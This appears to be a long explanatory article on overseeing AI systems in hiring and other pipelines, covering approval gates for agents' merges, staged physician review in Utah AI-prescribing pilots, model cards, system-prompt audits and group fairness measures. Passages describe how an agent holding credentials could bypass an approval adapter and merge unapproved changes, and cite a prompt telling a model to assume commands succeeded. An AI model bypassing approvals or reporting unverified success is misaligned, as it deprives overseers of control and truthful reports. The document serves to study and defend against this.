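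Before AI agents, the person who approved a merge typically held the login token that authorised it, so approving and merging were tied together. Now an agent may hold the token while a person reviews the changes separately, and the agent can merge them whether or not that person has approved. A log might accurately record an unapproved merge, but it cannot prevent one.

The guarded-commit design takes the credential away from the agent and gives it to a separate component, the commit adapter. At the start of a run, a program called the transaction manager fixes the version of the approval policy and notes which earlier decisions are already on record. A validator checks the agent's plan to make sure that every route to the merge passes through a suitable approval gate. When Alice decides, the system stores her decision with the evidence she saw, her identity and credentials, the policy version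 and the times. The adapter then merges the changes only if four conditions hold:

1. **The right gate was on the route actually taken.** Suppose any maintainer may approve changes to documentation, but only an infrastructure lead may approve changes to configuration. If the agent's change touches configuration, a maintainer's approval on the documentation route does not count. The adapter relies on a record of the steps that ran, which the agent's language model never supplies.
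2. **The decision belongs to this run's rules and records.** If the run began under version 8 of the policy, which requires a security scan, the adapter refuses an approval that Alice gave under version 7. It also checks that her decision rests on the same state of the approval record that the system fixed at the start.
3. **The approved item is unchanged.** The approval contains a fingerprint of the exact code change. If the agent adds one line afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches. When Alice edits the change herself, the system stores fingerprints of the original, her edit and the result, and the adapter may merge only the result.
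4. **Any shortcut was valid.** This condition matters when the system reuses an earlier approval or applies an automatic rule. A reused approval must meet tests of its own, and an automatic rule must have passed all the checks that the policy attaches to it.

If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the merge. A fault in the plan or route goes back to the validator, and a missing or invalid decision may go to a person. If the connection fails after Alice's approval is on record, the adapter tries again with an identifier meant to prevent a second merge. If a merge goes through without a record, the system blocks further actions on the same target or requests a new review.

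Bindschaedler and colleagues surveyed existing tools and found none that enforces all four conditions without extra work. GitHub's branch protection rules, for example, tie an approval to the state of the code change, but not to the evidence the reviewer saw or to the policy version.

The design depends on the agent having no other access to the credential. Many programming agents run commands with access to the user's own credentials, so they could bypass the adapter and merge directly. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest issuing short-lived credentials that work for one action, routing all requests through a server that checks approvals, or running the agent in a sandbox that contains no credentials. They leave each organisation to implement these measures. If the agent cannot access the credential, an attacker who takes it over can still stop a merge but cannot forge an approval. Someone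 who controls the adapter or the approval store can defeat the whole design.

The design has one approver for each gate, so it does not yet support policies that require two roles to approve the same change, such as the code's owner and a security reviewer. This is an important gap for separation of duties. The design can show that someone with the required role approved this exact change on the recorded evidence. That is much more than a record showing only that Alice approved, though it does not establish that her decision was right.

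### Reusing an earlier approval

To avoid asking Alice the same question twice, the system may reuse an earlier decision if the policy version is the same, the material matches, and the earlier reviewer's credentials still meet the current requirement. If Alice has since left the infrastructure team, her old approval may no longer count. Each reuse gets a new record that points to the original decision. A reused approval cannot be the source for another one, so each of these records points directly to a human decision or a declared automatic rule.

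The hard part is deciding what counts as matching material. For code, Bindschaedler and colleagues required the same repository, policy version and automated check results, and the same change once details such as line endings had been standardized. For translation, they compared the source passage, language pair and policy version. For writing suggestions, they compared the preceding text, prompt template and policy version.

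The last two definitions leave out the item under review, which is the machine's draft translation or the suggestion. A reviewer may approve one suggestion and reasonably reject another for the same paragraph. An employer would make an extreme version of this mistake by rejecting an applicant because someone else was rejected for the same job under the same criteria, without comparing their résumés.

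### What the tests measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues first tested the validator on 999 artificial plans with branching routes. Some were sound, while others had no gate, a gate of the wrong kind, or a gate that covered only some of the routes. The validator judged every plan correctly. The researchers made the plans and chose the faults themselves, so the result shows that the checking method works on those faults, but not how often a determined agent would evade it.

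They then used the 271,035 public traces from their playback test to estimate how many reviews the system could have avoided and how often its decision would have differed from the person's. The disagreement figures here are shares of all traces, including those a person would still have reviewed.

| Type of decision | Traces | Avoided by reuse alone | Disagreement | Avoided by reuse and rules | Disagreement |
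| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code changes | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% | 27.6% |

Strict matching for code saved almost no reviews. The looser matching for writing saved nearly three quarters of them, but about 38% of the reused decisions differed from what the writer had chosen. The equivalent rate for translation is roughly 32%, calculated by dividing the two figures for reuse alone. Different people may have made different choices, but leaving the drafts out of the comparison probably contributed to the mismatches.

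The researchers tried automatic rules for code and translation, with very different effects. The code rule let changes skip review if they affected only documentation. With this rule and reuse together, about 1% of the avoided reviews would have ended differently. For the translation rule alone, the figure was 63%, as mentioned earlier. This is the disagreement the rule added (5.20% of all cases) divided by the further reviews it avoided (8.21%).

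In the translation data, reviewers either approved or edited each passage, so a disagreement means that a reviewer edited a passage the rule would have published unchanged. Some of these edits were stylistic, but even those show that the rule skipped work a reviewer wanted to do. The rule checked length, terms and structure but not whether the text read well, which was apparently much of what reviewers were there to fix.

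Checking the approver's credentials is central to the design, but none of the traces contained proof of them. The researchers therefore invented credentials, making 75% valid and the rest missing, expired or for the wrong role, and confirmed that the system refused every invalid one. This tests the program's logic but not how real organisations issue or withdraw authority. The researchers did not test a live deployment or compare the design with an ordinary approval process. For now, the case for guarded commits rests mainly on the argument that an action should be impossible without a matching approval. That argument seems sound to the extent that an organisation can keep the credential away from the agent.

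### Relaxing approval in stages

Requiring approval for every action takes a lot of reviewers' time, but the translation results show that a plausible shortcut can fail badly. An organisation can begin with full approval and relax it as evidence accumulates. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that Utah had let the company Nolla Health try this approach with acne treatment, under three stages of physician review.

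For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription before it takes effect. In the second stage, which runs up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and physicians review them all afterwards. In the third, physicians review only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the review schedule as daily in the second stage and weekly in the third. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which draws on a company blog post, instead gives two physicians per prescription in the first stage, reviews at least weekly in the second, and a 10% sample each month in the third. Depending on which account is right, a patient prescribed the wrong cream in the second stage might wait a day or a week before a physician notices.

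The limits on what the AI may do are as important as the reviews. It can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it may not treat severe acne or anyone under 18. A mistake is therefore less likely to cause lasting harm than with most medicines. Patients also have weekly check-ins, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, and those who are not improving go to a clinician.

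ABC News reports that the pilot's first two stages last at least four and eight weeks, and that moving on requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The state's policy office says that the pilot cannot advance if it misses a benchmark. The pilot began on 5 October 2026, so the third stage cannot start before 28 December.

The thresholds are easier to meet than they may sound. Nolla Health says that clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations before the pilot, so the company had reason to expect to pass. If each patient had a 1% chance of a serious adverse event, the chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. The first stage can therefore reveal common problems but can easily miss rare ones. The pilot relies on the low risk of the treatments and on the second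 stage to address those.

Sampling in the third stage has a similar weakness. If the AI issued 300 prescriptions in a month and three were wrong, a random 10% sample would miss all three about 73% of the time. The company also promises that a physician will review every case with a side effect or a referral. That should catch some mistakes that the sample misses, but only if the patient notices something and reports it.

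An earlier Utah pilot shows how overall totals can mislead. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a Doctronic system that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians were to check its output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

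Originally, the whole pilot could move to lighter review once the system had filled 250 prescriptions in total, so filling many prescriptions for common blood-pressure tablets might have led to lighter review of a drug it had hardly handled. The state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medications, and must still approve the move. An employer relaxing approval for résumé screening could likewise count each type of job separately, since good results in screening sales applicants are weak evidence of how well the system screens software engineers.

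These pilots also leave a legal question open. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can suspend its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the acne system is a medical device that needs federal permission.

Patients in the acne pilot can report that their skin has got worse, but an employer rarely learns that an applicant it rejected would have done the job well. If recruiters relaxed their checks because they agreed with the model 95% of the time, they might never discover the mistakes that they and the model share. An employer could find some of these mistakes by having a second recruiter assess a random sample of rejected applicants without seeing the model's score, then interviewing a few of those the second recruiter would have kept.

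## The case for publishing model and data statements

An employer can reassess rejected applicants because it has their files, but the rejected software engineer has only an email. Audit trails and approval records usually stay inside the organisation, so an applicant, a journalist or a company considering the same screener has to rely on what the developer publishes. Advocates of published statements argue that outsiders can question a system only if they know what its developers built it from, tested it on and meant it for.

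Another argument for statements is that writing one can improve the system. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) traces this argument to the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Batya Friedman, who held that documenting design decisions makes developers think about how those decisions shape a system's behaviour. A data engineer who has to write "all résumés came from Ireland" may notice that the data is too narrow before any outsider does.

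### From data statements to system cards

Bender and Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 for collections of text and speech. A data statement covers why the material was chosen, which variety of a language it contains, who wrote or spoke it and in what situation, and who labelled it. A system trained on one group's language may work worse for another group, and nobody can predict this without knowing whose language is in the training data.

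*Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, first circulated the same year and applies to data of any kind. Its questions cover why the creators made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, which uses suit it, how they distribute it and who will maintain it.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues extended the idea to models in 2019. A model card lists the model's version, intended uses, uses its developers advise against, training and test data, results and known limitations. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results for separate groups of people as well as overall, because a good average can hide poor results for a minority.

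A finished product also has standing instructions, filters and tools, which a model card may leave out. AI companies now often publish system cards, which describe a model and some of its safeguards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documents for five leading models. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the most extensive safety sections, with tests by several outside organisations, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 had the most detailed reporting on the system as a whole. The paper criticises many system cards as too general to act on, and others as incomplete or hard for outside auditors to understand. An AI company's system card also cannot cover the prompts and job criteria that an employer adds later.

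### A sample statement for the résumé screener

Suppose the employer in the earlier examples adapted a general-purpose model for its own hiring and published a short data statement and model card, both invented here for illustration.

| Line | Entry | What a reader could foresee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Data statement** | | |
| Source | 40,000 résumés sent to the employer's Dublin office, 2017–2022 | The model may misjudge foreign degrees and job titles, and newer software tools |
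| Language | English, mostly as written in Ireland | Applicants who write a different variety of English may score lower |
| Writers | 80% men, 20% women; age not recorded | The model had fewer examples from women, and nobody can check results by age |
| Labels | Six recruiters' past decisions to shortlist or reject, one recruiter per résumé | The model may copy these recruiters' preferences, including unfair ones |
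| Exclusions | 9% of files removed because software could not extract the text | Unusual layouts may cause errors |
| **Model card** | | |
| Version | screener-0218, tested with prompt template 11 | The results may not apply to another template |
| Intended use | Ranking applicants for software jobs before a recruiter reads every résumé | Using it for sales jobs, or to reject people automatically, goes beyond the tests |
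| Test data | 2,000 further résumés from the same Dublin collection | The test could not reveal problems with applicants from elsewhere |
| Results | Same decision as the recruiter in 83% of cases: 85% for men, 75% for women | The model may be less reliable for women |

If the employer begins using the screener for its Toronto office, anyone who has read the statement's source and test-data lines will have a reason to ask for a test of how it handles Canadian qualifications. The statement does not prove that the screener handles them badly, but the employer would find it hard to claim that nobody could have known of the risk.

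The last line shows why Mitchell and colleagues wanted separate results. The model matched the recruiter for 1,360 of the 1,600 men in the test set (85%) and 300 of the 400 women (75%). The overall rate is 83% (1,660 of 2,000), close to the rate for men because most of the résumés came from men. A card with only the overall rate would hide the ten-point gap. Even the separate rates only measure agreement with past recruiters, who may have judged some applicants unfairly.

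Vaguer wording would be much less useful. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, criticise cards that include the warning that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing the tests or the failures observed. If the sample card used "may show bias" instead, the warning would be true of almost any screener, and the Toronto office could not use it to decide what to test.

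### The EU's summary of training data

Until recently, publishing such statements was largely voluntary. The EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries.

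The first part of the template identifies the provider and the model and gives the types and overall size of the data. Later parts cover the main sources, such as public datasets and crawled websites, and how the provider processed the data. The European Commission also included a line for the summary's version, with links to earlier versions.

The law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* describes the template as a way to help providers meet their obligation and to support enforcement of other laws, including copyright and data protection. A publisher might use a summary to find out whether a provider took text from its website. An applicant would learn less, because the summary covers the general model and might omit the 40,000 Dublin résumés, which probably matter more to the score.

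### Documenting a model that judges

A résumé screener is an example of a language model used as a judge, because it scores other people's work against criteria. Chehbouni and colleagues propose a set of documents for such models, which they call LLJ Cards, short for "LLMs as judges". Developers would answer 45 questions on five cards:

- **Context** covers the field of use, the cases the model will judge, the people affected and the background of the people designing the evaluation.
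- **Evaluation criteria** covers what the developers want to measure, how they chose and checked the criteria, and whether anyone should measure it at all.
- **Prototyping** covers the models and prompts they tried, whether they included hard cases, and when they stopped adjusting.
- **Pipeline** covers the model version, the date of access, the prompt and the way the software calculates the final score.
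- **Evaluation** covers how they tested the judge, what harm a wrong result could cause and when they plan to retire the system.

An ordinary model card could leave out several of these disclosures. For example, developers must disclose whether they changed the criteria after seeing results. If the employer tried 30 prompts and published only the one that best matched its recruiters, some of the 83% agreement may be luck, and a reader would need to know about the other 29.

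Chehbouni and colleagues also object to the common practice of validating such models by comparing their scores with a reference such as human ratings, because agreement with the reference is only one part of validity. In hiring, developers would also have to explain why past recruiters' decisions are a good measure of who can do the job. The researchers designed the cards for summarising text, checking safety and labelling data, so an employer would have to adapt them.

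### Auditing the hidden instructions

Even a detailed card may leave out the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AISPA* that a well-trained model can still work against its users if these instructions tell it to. They took system prompts for 88 commercial AI products from six online collections of leaked or officially disclosed prompts. They checked the prompts for instructions that protect users or work against them, under eight headings including truthfulness, privacy, user control and fairness.

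The audit had three rounds:

1. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, divided each prompt into roughly sentence-length instructions and proposed labels, casting a wide net.
2. Six trained annotators rejected labels that the text did not support and added instructions the model had missed. In a calibration exercise on 20 instructions, their agreement score was 0.933 out of 1.
3. Three experts made the final decisions. They called an instruction problematic only if all three agreed, because a false accusation could damage a company's reputation.

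The abstract gives a figure of 3,249 instructions, but the final dataset has 2,420 labels, 2,346 protective and 74 problematic, on 1,818 separate passages. All but one of the 88 products had at least one protective instruction, and 21 had protective instructions under all eight headings. The experts found at least one problematic instruction in 34 products (39%). This count is cautious because it required unanimity. The experts set aside another 29 borderline passages, such as an instruction never to suggest ending a conversation.

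Some of the problematic instructions would matter a great deal in a pipeline with human approval. One was for the model to "assume the terminal executed the command successfully and proceed" if a command showed no result. A screener with a similar instruction might report an email as sent when the mail server had refused it. Another was to work users' personal information into answers without saying so.

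Lin and colleagues report that prompts became more protective between 2024 and the end of 2025, as the average number of protective labels per product rose from 15.0 to 38.4. Over the same period, the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters to more than 30,000, so the number of protective labels per thousand characters fell from about 1.7 to at most 1.3. Much of the increase in labels may reflect longer prompts, and a count of instructions does not show whether the model follows them.

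Another gap in the method, especially important for hiring, is that Lin and colleagues exclude "core logic" (instructions the product needs to do its job) because they regard these instructions as design decisions. An auditor would therefore examine "be polite to applicants" but might skip "give higher scores to people without career breaks", which could affect far more people. An employer adopting the method would need to drop this exclusion.

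### How complete published statements are

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has scored large developers since 2023, is the broadest measure of what AI companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of information. The average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

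Companies were especially secretive about the subjects that data statements cover. On average they earned 15% of the points for describing the properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages, and 31% for explaining how they acquired it, compared with 69% for their acceptable-use policies. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released the model.

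The average was 17 points higher in 2024, at 58, but the two scores are not directly comparable. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 items unchanged, made several of the others stricter, and added four companies, including the two with the lowest scores. The evidence that companies are cooperating less is stronger. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

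In the 2024 edition of the Index, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 items after the researchers asked them for reports. IBM earned every point for describing the data, computing power and other resources behind its model, so full disclosure is at least possible. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage other companies from describing their data. A company with more to fear from such a lawsuit than IBM may reasonably choose to disclose less.

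Studies of individual model cards mostly use Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Chae and colleagues examined its 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 and found that 498 had a card. They counted 376 models with safety-related content and 106 with a policy on acceptable use. Only 183 cards contained a keyword related to harmful bias. This measure is generous because it would include a card that said "we did not test for bias".

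Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to extract information on 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. On average, the tool found 19.5% of the model-card information it searched for. It found named datasets for 39% of the models, technical limitations for 17% and a safety assessment for 10%. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text.

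Some of this apparent secrecy probably reflects errors by the tool, which found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, an implausible result. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 popular cards by hand and found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. Those cards were unusually long, with a median of about 1,040 words, compared with fewer than 500 for popular models generally. The true share of models with such sections is probably between the two results.

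Inconsistent headings make automatic extraction harder. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in 100 cards, including 97 for usage information. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's design and test measures, while about 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially.

Researchers disagree about whether popular models have better documentation. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) found that more popular models tended to have more complete cards. Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship, but they looked only at the top 500 models, so they could not have seen a difference between well-known and obscure ones. They also counted keywords, while *AdaQE-CG* scored how completely each card covered a set of fields.

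A high score depends heavily on what the researchers look for. Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI about 80%, although it had one of the two lowest scores in Wan and colleagues' Index. Mamirov and colleagues gave nearly half the weight to safety tests and critical risks, and had language models judge the public documents. Wan and colleagues also scored training data, computing power and how people use the model after release. They assessed Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed documents for the later Grok 4.1. An employer choosing a supplier would learn more from which items are missing than from either total.

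### When the system changes after publication

The strongest objection to published statements is that each one describes a release, and Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that the deployed system may have changed since. This objection would apply even if every statement were complete.

In the sample card, for example, the employer tested the screener with template 11, but the March trace shows that the software engineer's application went through template 12. If the new template puts more emphasis on automated testing, the 83% agreement may no longer hold. The employer could also replace the job criteria or train the model on another year of résumés, and each change could make a different line of the statement wrong. Mamirov and colleagues report that developers rarely update the documents after major changes to models.

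Defenders of published statements reply that developers can version the statements, as they do software. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites earlier research that recommended adding a section on versions to the standard card. All 13 companies in the Index publish a log of changes to their models. Six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, do not explain how they number and retire versions, so a customer may struggle to tell which model a change affected.

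An employer can also link each statement to its logs by recording the fingerprint of the relevant model card whenever it releases a new model or template. Each application's trace already includes the release number, so an investigator could look up the card that was in force on 9 March. A simple program could compare the template in the trace with the one on the card. If the trace lists template 12 and the card lists template 11, the program could stop the release until somebody repeats the test or approves an exception.

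This reply seems good enough for changes that the organisation makes itself. It works less well when a supplier changes a model without announcing it, because the employer's log may show the same version name before and after. The employer could run a fixed set of test résumés every week and investigate when the scores shift, but it could still miss small changes or changes that affect only unusual résumés.

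### What outsiders still cannot check

A fingerprint does not help if the model card was wrong from the start. The applicant cannot inspect the 40,000 résumés to check whether they all came from Dublin, or find out whether the employer left another dataset off the list.

Some researchers are trying to let others check claims about a model's training without publishing the data. Erfan and colleagues describe tools that create a signed record during training, including fingerprints of the datasets, and tools that use special hardware to link the finished model to its data and settings. Such a record could prove that a file was used in a particular training run, but not whose résumés the file contained or what data the underlying general model had been trained on earlier.

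Test results are also hard to check. If some applicants applied twice, near-copies of their résumés could appear in both the training data and the test data, which would make the screener look better than it is. None of the 13 companies in the Index adequately disclosed such overlap for its own model. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat their capability tests.

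Publishing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) lets anyone with suitable equipment run their own tests. However, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases described as open and found that none came with the full information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A researcher could test how such a model scores Canadian résumés, but would have to guess why the scores were low.

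The live configuration is even harder to check from outside. Lin and colleagues had to rely partly on leaked prompts, and although they compared copies from different collections, matching copies may still be out of date. They propose that independent auditors review system prompts in confidence before a product launches and publish only whether each one passed. This would protect trade secrets and make it harder for attackers to exploit the prompts. The employer could change a prompt after it passed, so the auditor would also need continuing access to the release log, which an applicant does not have.

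## The case for measuring results across groups

An employer's pipeline may shortlist one group of applicants far more often than another even if the employer logs every step, has an authorised recruiter approve every rejection and publishes an accurate model card. The recruiter who rejected the software engineer saw a low score and a plausible reason, and would probably see much the same for the next applicant. The disparity appears only when somebody counts outcomes across many applications, as a fairness audit does.

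Trying to remove bias from a model does not guarantee equal results across groups. The company pymetrics, which assessed job applicants through online games, aimed to remove bias from every model it built. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.2 million applications that pymetrics models had scored between 2018 and 2022. For some positions, the models still recommended Black or Asian applicants much less often than other applicants. These were not language models, but the reason for measuring outcomes is the same.

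An employer can use a gap between groups to decide where to investigate. The gap does not prove discrimination, since one group may contain more people with the required skills.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths guideline

The simplest measure is a group's selection rate at a given step, from which the impact ratio follows:

selection rate = number selected ÷ number who applied

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

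Under a US federal guideline, agencies generally treat an impact ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as evidence of adverse impact, which occurs when a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The guideline is not the legal test for discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) calling it "merely a rule of thumb".

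Federal support for this approach has also weakened. Bommasani and colleagues note that a 2025 executive order put disparate impact, the legal theory behind the approach, under scrutiny. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued that enforcing the theory contradicts the main US employment discrimination statute. Employers can still use the calculation to find problems.

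A low ratio can be bad luck, so Bommasani and colleagues also require the gap to be statistically significant. For groups A and B with selection rates *s*A and *s*B and applicant numbers *n*A and *n*B, they calculate:

*z* = (*s*A − *s*B) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*A + 1/*n*B)]

Here *p* is the selection rate of the two groups combined. If the groups had equal chances of selection, a *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur about 5% of the time.

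### Equal error rates, and why the measures conflict

Selection rates ignore whether the applicants could do the job. Another approach compares the mistakes the screener makes in each group:

miss rate = qualified applicants rejected ÷ all qualified applicants

false-pass rate = unqualified applicants shortlisted ÷ all unqualified applicants

A screener has equal error rates if it rejects the same share of qualified candidates, and passes the same share of unqualified candidates, in every group. The sample model card did not include these rates. The screener disagreed with recruiters more often about women, but the extra disagreements could have been about qualified women it rejected or unqualified women it passed.

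A screener usually cannot have both equal error rates and equal selection rates across groups. Suppose 50% of the 600 applicants in group A are qualified but only 30% of the 400 in group B are, perhaps because fewer of them could afford the relevant course. If the screener misses 20% of qualified people and passes 10% of unqualified people in both groups, it selects 45% of group A and 31% of group B.

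| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified applicants | 300 | 120 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 240 | 96 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 30 | 28 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 31% |
| Share of the shortlist that is qualified | 89% | 77% |

The two groups have identical error rates, but the impact ratio is 0.31 ÷ 0.45, or 0.69, which is below four-fifths. To reach 0.8 without changing anything for group A, the screener would have to shortlist 20 more people from group B. Group B's error rates would then no longer match group A's.

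The last row of the table shows a further conflict. A shortlisted person from group B is less likely to be qualified than one from group A, although the screener made each kind of mistake at the same rate in both groups. A recruiter who noticed this might start to distrust shortlisted applicants from group B.

The conflict between selection rates and error rates does not depend on these particular numbers. If *q* is the qualified share of a group, *t* the share of qualified people who pass and *f* the false-pass rate, then:

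selection rate = *q* × *t* + (1 − *q*) × *f*

When *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the gap between their selection rates is (*q*A − *q*B) × (*t* − *f*), here 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The gap is zero only if the groups are equally qualified, or if the screener passes unqualified people as often as qualified ones, which would make it useless.

The choice between the measures depends partly on how much one trusts the label "qualified". Equal error rates seem the fairer aim if the label comes from a sound test of the work. But if it comes from past recruiters' opinions, a screener could have equal error rates and still reproduce the recruiters' prejudices. An employer also cannot calculate a miss rate without separately assessing some of the applicants it rejected. Selection rates need only counts, which is probably part of why regulators use them.

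### When a model and a recruiter both select

In a pipeline with an approval gate, applicants go through two rounds of selection. Suppose a model shortlists 180 of 600 applicants in group A and 80 of 400 in group B, and recruiters then approve 90 of the shortlisted applicants in group A and 44 in group B for interview.

| | Group A | Group B | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model shortlists | 180 of 600 (30%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 0.67 |
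| Recruiters approve | 90 of 180 (50%) | 44 of 80 (55%) | 1.10 |
| Both stages together | 90 of 600 (15%) | 44 of 400 (11%) | 0.73 |

The final ratio is the product of the ratios at the two stages (0.667 × 1.10 = 0.733), because each group's final rate is its shortlisting rate multiplied by its approval rate. This holds only if the comparison group stays the same throughout. The usual definition would make group B the comparison group at the second stage, because its rate is higher there. An auditor who followed that definition would report 0.91 for group A at that stage, and the product of the two ratios would no longer equal the final ratio.

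Auditors who examined only the model would report 0.67 and miss whatever the recruiters did. If they examined only the final result, they would report 0.73 but could not tell which stage produced the gap. They might also dismiss the gap as chance, because *z* for the final rates is only 1.82. For the model's stage *z* is 3.53, which chance would very rarely produce.

The final rates could be equal even though the model shortlisted the two groups at different rates. If recruiters had approved 60 of the 80 people shortlisted from group B, both final rates would be 15% and the ratio would be 1.0. But the model would still have turned away 80% of group B, compared with 70% of group A. At group A's shortlisting rate, another 40 people from group B would have reached a recruiter. Recruiters could also introduce a disparity by approving one group less often after a balanced model.

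The 1.10 is weak evidence that recruiters corrected the model. With only 260 people on the shortlist, *z* for the second stage is about 0.74, so the difference could easily be chance. Even a real difference could arise without any correction. If the model applied a higher threshold to group B, the people it shortlisted from that group would be stronger on average, and recruiters would approve more of them. An audit of these totals cannot show whether reviewers resist biased recommendations or follow them, but researchers have run experiments on that question.

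### Samples that are too small and totals that are too broad

Now suppose only 30 people from group A and 20 from group B apply, and the model shortlists nine from A and four from B. The rates are again 30% and 20%, and the ratio is still 0.67, but *z* falls to 0.79. By this calculation, if the model treated the groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 43% of the time. One more shortlisted person from group B would raise the ratio to 0.83, above the guideline, and two more would raise it to 1.0.

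A good ratio from such a sample is equally weak evidence that the model is fair. At these selection rates and proportions, the employer would need roughly 310 applicants for the gap to be statistically significant.

Combining data from many jobs gives a larger sample but can hide adverse impact in individual jobs. Across all of pymetrics' positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a comfortable ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they tested, and these positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and about 15% of applications.

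In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, describes how a hiring model can look balanced on average without being balanced for each type of job. It may select too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. The extra warehouse interviews do not help the applicants rejected for finance jobs.

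When researchers test hundreds of positions, some will appear to have adverse impact by chance. Correcting for this lowered the share of positions with apparent adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. The corrected figure may be too low, since about 62% of applicants had not reported belonging to any of the four racial groups in the study, and many positions had too little data to test. For Black applicants, the researchers could test only 772 of 1,746 positions.

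Even a position-by-position audit does not identify people whom the same supplier's models reject everywhere they apply. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, more than if the decisions had been independent. An employer that examines only its own applicants cannot detect this pattern.

### Changing only the name

An employer with too few applicants for a reliable ratio can use a paired test. The tester copies a résumé, changes only a signal of group membership, usually the name, and compares the results for the two versions. Since both versions have the same qualifications, a consistent difference must come from the signal.

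Economists developed the method by testing human recruiters. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, describe two of the best-known experiments. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms and found a smaller gap of 1.6 points.

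A well-known early example in language technology is a 2024 study of embedding models by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan. These models convert texts into lists of numbers and can rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. In the study, they mostly favoured names associated with white people and with men. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because employers can use much newer models that read a résumé and write a judgement.

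Gao and colleagues adapted the 2022 experiment to 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of fictional applicants for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The applicants in each pair differed only in their first and last names. The researchers prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and output "yes" or "no" to a phone interview, with the temperature set to zero and any hidden reasoning switched off.

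In most pairs, both applicants get the same answer. The gap comes entirely from the discordant pairs, where one applicant gets a "yes" and the other a "no". For GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, only the white-named applicant succeeded in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The gap is therefore (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If names made no difference, the 1,396 discordant pairs should have split roughly evenly, and chance would almost never produce a split this uneven.

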